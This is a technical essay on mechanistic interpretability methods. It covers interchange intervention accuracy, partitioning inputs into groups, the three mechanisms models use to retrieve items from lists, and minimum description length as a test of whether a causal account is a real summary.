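If A, B and C are independent and each is true half of the time, "A and B" has the same value in both inputs for 62.5% of pairs. The expected IIA is 62.5% plus half of the remaining 37.5%, or about 81%, which is close to the observed 78%.

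The division therefore suggested that "A and B" was the missing variable, and DAS found an almost perfect match for it at a later position. The researchers repeated the procedure on an earlier, weaker match for "A and B" and found A and B themselves. They conclude that the network computes "(A and B) or C" and not "(A or C) and (B or C)", which always gives the same answer.

This example shows how a mediocre score can help improve a summary. But the researchers could easily recognise the missing variable because they had built the task from A, B and C. In a language model, someone has to look at the groups and guess what the inputs have in common. A high score within a group can also be weak evidence. When "A and B" is true, the answer is always true, so no swap within that group should change it, and a patch with no effect would score 100%.

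### Positions in a list

The second test used Gemma-2-2B on prompts with ten clauses like "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question about one of them. According to the summary, the model finds the position of the relevant clause and then fetches the answer from there. The model answers over 98% of these prompts correctly.

Among 512 prompts, only 24% of pairs were connected, so a group with almost every pair connected could contain at most about half of the prompts. The group Li and colleagues found consists mostly of questions about the first three clauses and the last one. The summary usually failed for the six clauses in the middle.

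They then tested two classifiers on new prompts. The first used only the position of the clause, and swaps within the group it selected had an IIA of 90%. The second used features from a sparse autoencoder and reached 98%. The first gives a lower IIA, but it fits in one sentence, and anyone can apply it before running the model. If the four positions are equally common, three quarters of the swaps in the group should change the answer, so a patch with no effect would score about 25%.

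### The language of a city

The third test used the language attribute from RAVEL, the benchmark in which a swap should change one fact about a city and leave the others alone. The subspace that Li and colleagues trained in Llama-3.1-8B with the multi-task version of DAS had an IIA of only 14.3% on held-out data. Their method found one group of English-speaking cities and another of Spanish-speaking cities, and swaps within each group had an IIA of about 98%. A classifier predicted a city's group with 90% accuracy.

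Li and colleagues conclude that the subspace separates a few major languages and does not represent language in general. The 98% is weak evidence even for that, because if both cities are English-speaking, the predicted answer after the swap is English, which the model would have given anyway. A patch with no effect would score 100% in both groups and could score close to 14.3% overall. For example, if 30% of the cities were English-speaking, 20% were Spanish-speaking and the rest had many different languages, a little over 13% of pairs would share a language. Comparing the result with the no-patch rate would show whether the subspace has any effect. Swapping English into Spanish-speaking cities would test more directly whether it carries language.

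### Three mechanisms at once

The failure in the middle of the list has a more detailed explanation. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, propose that models retrieve such answers with three mechanisms at the same time:

- The **positional** mechanism looks for the clause at a certain position in the list.
- The **lexical** mechanism looks for the clause that contains the word in the question.
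- The **reflexive** mechanism follows a pointer to the answer word itself.

The reflexive mechanism is useful because the model processes text from left to right. In "Tim loves tea", it processes "Tim" before "tea", so it cannot store "tea" at the position of "Tim" for later use in answering "Who loves tea?" But it can store a pointer to "Tim" at the position of "tea".

On an ordinary prompt, all three mechanisms select the same answer. To separate them, the researchers built pairs of prompts like this one:

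| | Clauses | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea | What does Tim love? | tea |
| Source | Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea | What does Ann love? | pie |

They replaced the whole state at the last token of the base with the source's, just before the layer where the model retrieves the answer. The positional mechanism predicts "jam", because the source's question is about the second clause and the base's second clause contains "jam". The lexical mechanism looks up Ann in the base and predicts "ale". The reflexive mechanism points to "pie", which also occurs in the base. If the patch has no effect, the answer is still "tea".

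The patch may produce "pie" by copying the finished answer from the source. Gur-Arieh and colleagues checked this by changing the source's answer to "cod", a word that does not occur in the base. The model did not answer "cod" after a patch at the same layer, but it did after a patch one layer later. The earlier state therefore seems to hold a pointer, which fails when its target is missing from the base.

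With 20 clauses, the positional mechanism dominated only at the two ends of the list. In the middle, it accounted for about 20% of answers, and many of the other answers came from clauses close to the predicted position.

### Fitting the mixture

The combined account in this study does not divide the inputs. It adds up the support from all three mechanisms for each clause $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P,\ \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbb{1}[i = i_L] + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbb{1}[i = i_R]$$

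The positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms select the clauses $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ respectively. The first term is a bell curve centred on $i_P$, and its width σ varies with the position. Each of the other two terms supports only the clause its mechanism selects, with a weight that depends on where that clause is. Converting the totals to probabilities predicts how often the model will choose each clause.

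With 20 clauses, there are 8,000 combinations of $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$. Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran 150 swaps for each combination and averaged the model's probabilities. They fitted the weights on 70% of the combinations, used 15% for validation, and tested on the remaining 15%.

The table shows the results for Gemma-2-2B on prompts about musicians, their genres and their instruments. The scores measure the similarity between predicted and actual probabilities, where 1 is a perfect match.

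| Account | Question about the musician | Question about the genre | Question about the instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the positional mechanism | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without the lexical mechanism | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive mechanism | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| One exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every clause | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

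The account with one exact position, which earlier research favoured, does worse than treating every clause as equally likely, because it gets no credit when the model answers from a neighbouring clause. Replacing the bell curve in the full mixture with an exact position lowers the average score from 0.95 to 0.85. Much of the improvement therefore comes from describing the errors of the positional mechanism.

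A similarity of 0.95 doesn't mean that the account predicts 95% of individual answers. If an account gives "jam" a probability of 1 while the model gives "jam" and "ale" 0.5 each, the similarity is still 0.69. Averaging over 150 swaps also hides differences between prompts with the same combination of positions. The test combinations are only somewhat new, because the weight for each position comes from other combinations with the same kind of prompt.

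The general pattern held in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. It also held when some irrelevant text was added between the clauses. With about 10,000 tokens of such text, though, the lexical mechanism was weaker, and positions in the first half of the list, apart from the first clause, had almost no influence. Weights fitted to short prompts would therefore be misleading for long ones.

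The mechanisms also interact, although the formula just adds them. For example, the reflexive mechanism suppresses the lexical one when the two select nearby clauses. Omitting these interactions seems to make little difference here, since replacing the bell curve with the model's measured response to position raised the scores only to between 0.96 and 0.98.

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi et al., 2026) applies the same approach to pronouns. In a typical prompt, a technician goes by "they", a customer goes by "she", and the model has to supply the technician's pronoun. The model might use the pronoun bound to the technician ("they"), the most recent one ("she"), or the stereotypical one for the job ("he"). A mixture of these three strategies accounts for 91–99.5% of behaviour, depending on the model.

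That is less impressive than it sounds, because there are only three possible answers. When the mechanisms disagree completely, each supports a different answer, so any single answer fits the account. In the list task, by contrast, a model can give 20 answers, and the lexical and reflexive mechanisms each support only one. Trinley and colleagues also found that the subspaces for binding and stereotype behaved much alike when they tested each on data designed for the others, so there may be only two mechanisms instead of three.

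### Testing groups on new inputs

A search for high-scoring groups will find some even if the groups mean nothing. Suppose 30% of swaps fail at random. Two inputs are then connected 49% of the time, and a sample of 512 inputs will usually contain a perfect group of 13. Running the same swaps again gives the same perfect score because the network is deterministic. Only new inputs can reveal the problem, since about 30% of their swaps will fail regardless of the rule used to assign them to the group.

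The experimenter therefore has to fix the rule first, then use it to assign inputs that played no part in forming the groups. Three results are worth reporting for these inputs:

- the share of inputs that the rule assigns to each group
- the IIA within each group, alongside the no-patch rate for that group
- the IIA for swaps between groups

The first guards against a rule that keeps only a few easy inputs. The last shows whether the division is necessary, because swaps between groups should fail more often if the network treats the groups differently. The position rule for Gemma passes the first half of this test, with an IIA of 90% on new prompts. The groups for GPT-2's sums and formulas have no rule to test.

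These checks are still necessary when the overall score is high. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports experiments on circuits, which are sets of components and connections supposed to carry out a task. The researchers mixed examples of two tasks that use different mechanisms and searched for one circuit. The resulting circuit could reproduce the model's behaviour on both tasks, but it combined parts of the two separate circuits, and nothing in the score indicated this.

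### When the groups become a lookup table

A perfect score is easier to get with smaller groups. For example, if the adder's inputs are grouped by the value of X + Y, even an irrelevant neuron has an IIA of 100%. If each input is in its own group, there are no swaps between different inputs that could fail.

The strength measure does not register this. For 1,000 inputs in equal groups, each with a non-trivial summary, it stays at 100% while the account predicts fewer and fewer swaps:

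| Number of groups | Strength | Share of swaps that stay within a group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 10 | 100% | 10% |
| 100 | 100% | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 0% |

The account should therefore have to predict all the swaps, with a penalty for its length. Statisticians do this with the minimum description length principle. They choose the account that gives the shortest complete record of the data, counting both the account itself and everything it fails to predict.

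Take the earlier adder that stores X + Y on one scale when X is even and on another when X is odd. Suppose an experimenter runs 10,000 swaps and wants to record the network's answer to each. There are 28 possible answers, so writing one down takes about 4.8 bits. An account that predicts some of the answers shortens the record, but the experimenter has to add the cost of stating the groups:

| Account | Length of the record (approx.) |
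|---|---|
| No summary | 48,000 bits |
| One summary for all inputs | 34,000 bits |
| Two groups, divided by whether X is even | 24,000 bits |
| The same two groups, listed input by input | 25,000 bits |
| Ten listed groups, each with only even or only odd X | 47,000 bits |
| One group per input | 48,000 bits |

The single summary is right half of the time, but the experimenter also has to mark which predictions fail. The rule about even numbers makes those marks unnecessary because it determines in advance which swaps the summary covers. Dividing the inputs into ten groups leaves so many swaps without a prediction that nearly all the benefit disappears, and using 1,000 groups is no better than having no summary. These figures leave out the few bits needed to state the summaries and ignore chance matches.

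By this standard, the mixture for lists is a real summary. For each type of question, it approximates 8,000 sets of 20 probabilities with 44 adjustable numbers, 40 of which are the separate weights for lexical and reflexive positions. It could probably be shorter, since dropping the lexical mechanism and its 20 weights lowers the score for questions about the musician only from 0.95 to 0.94.

### From three mechanisms to hundreds

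None of these studies combines more than a few mechanisms, and the number of separate groups would grow quickly with more. Ten independent yes-or-no conditions divide the inputs into 1,024 groups. At 300 swaps per group, enough to detect a failure rate of about 1%, checking even 200 groups would take 60,000 swaps within groups. Testing every ordered pair of different groups equally well would take about 12 million more.

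A weighted mixture grows more slowly. If each mechanism has one weight and they add up, 200 mechanisms need only 200 weights. But they also form 19,900 pairs, and each pair may interact. Inputs that separate so many mechanisms are also harder to find. Gur-Arieh and colleagues could test all 8,000 combinations of three positions, but a fourth mechanism would bring the number to 160,000. Li and colleagues acknowledge that most of their summaries have a single variable, and that interacting variables and accumulated errors may make large groups hard to find.

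For arithmetic, a mixture with one term per important neuron would be little shorter than the network's own weights, because an MLP's output is already a weighted sum of its neurons' activations. A shorter account is possible only if many neurons play similar roles, as the digit groups and periodic clusters found in Llama models suggest. An experimenter could start with one term for each family of neurons and split a family only when the split shortens the record of new swaps by more than the extra terms lengthen the mixture.
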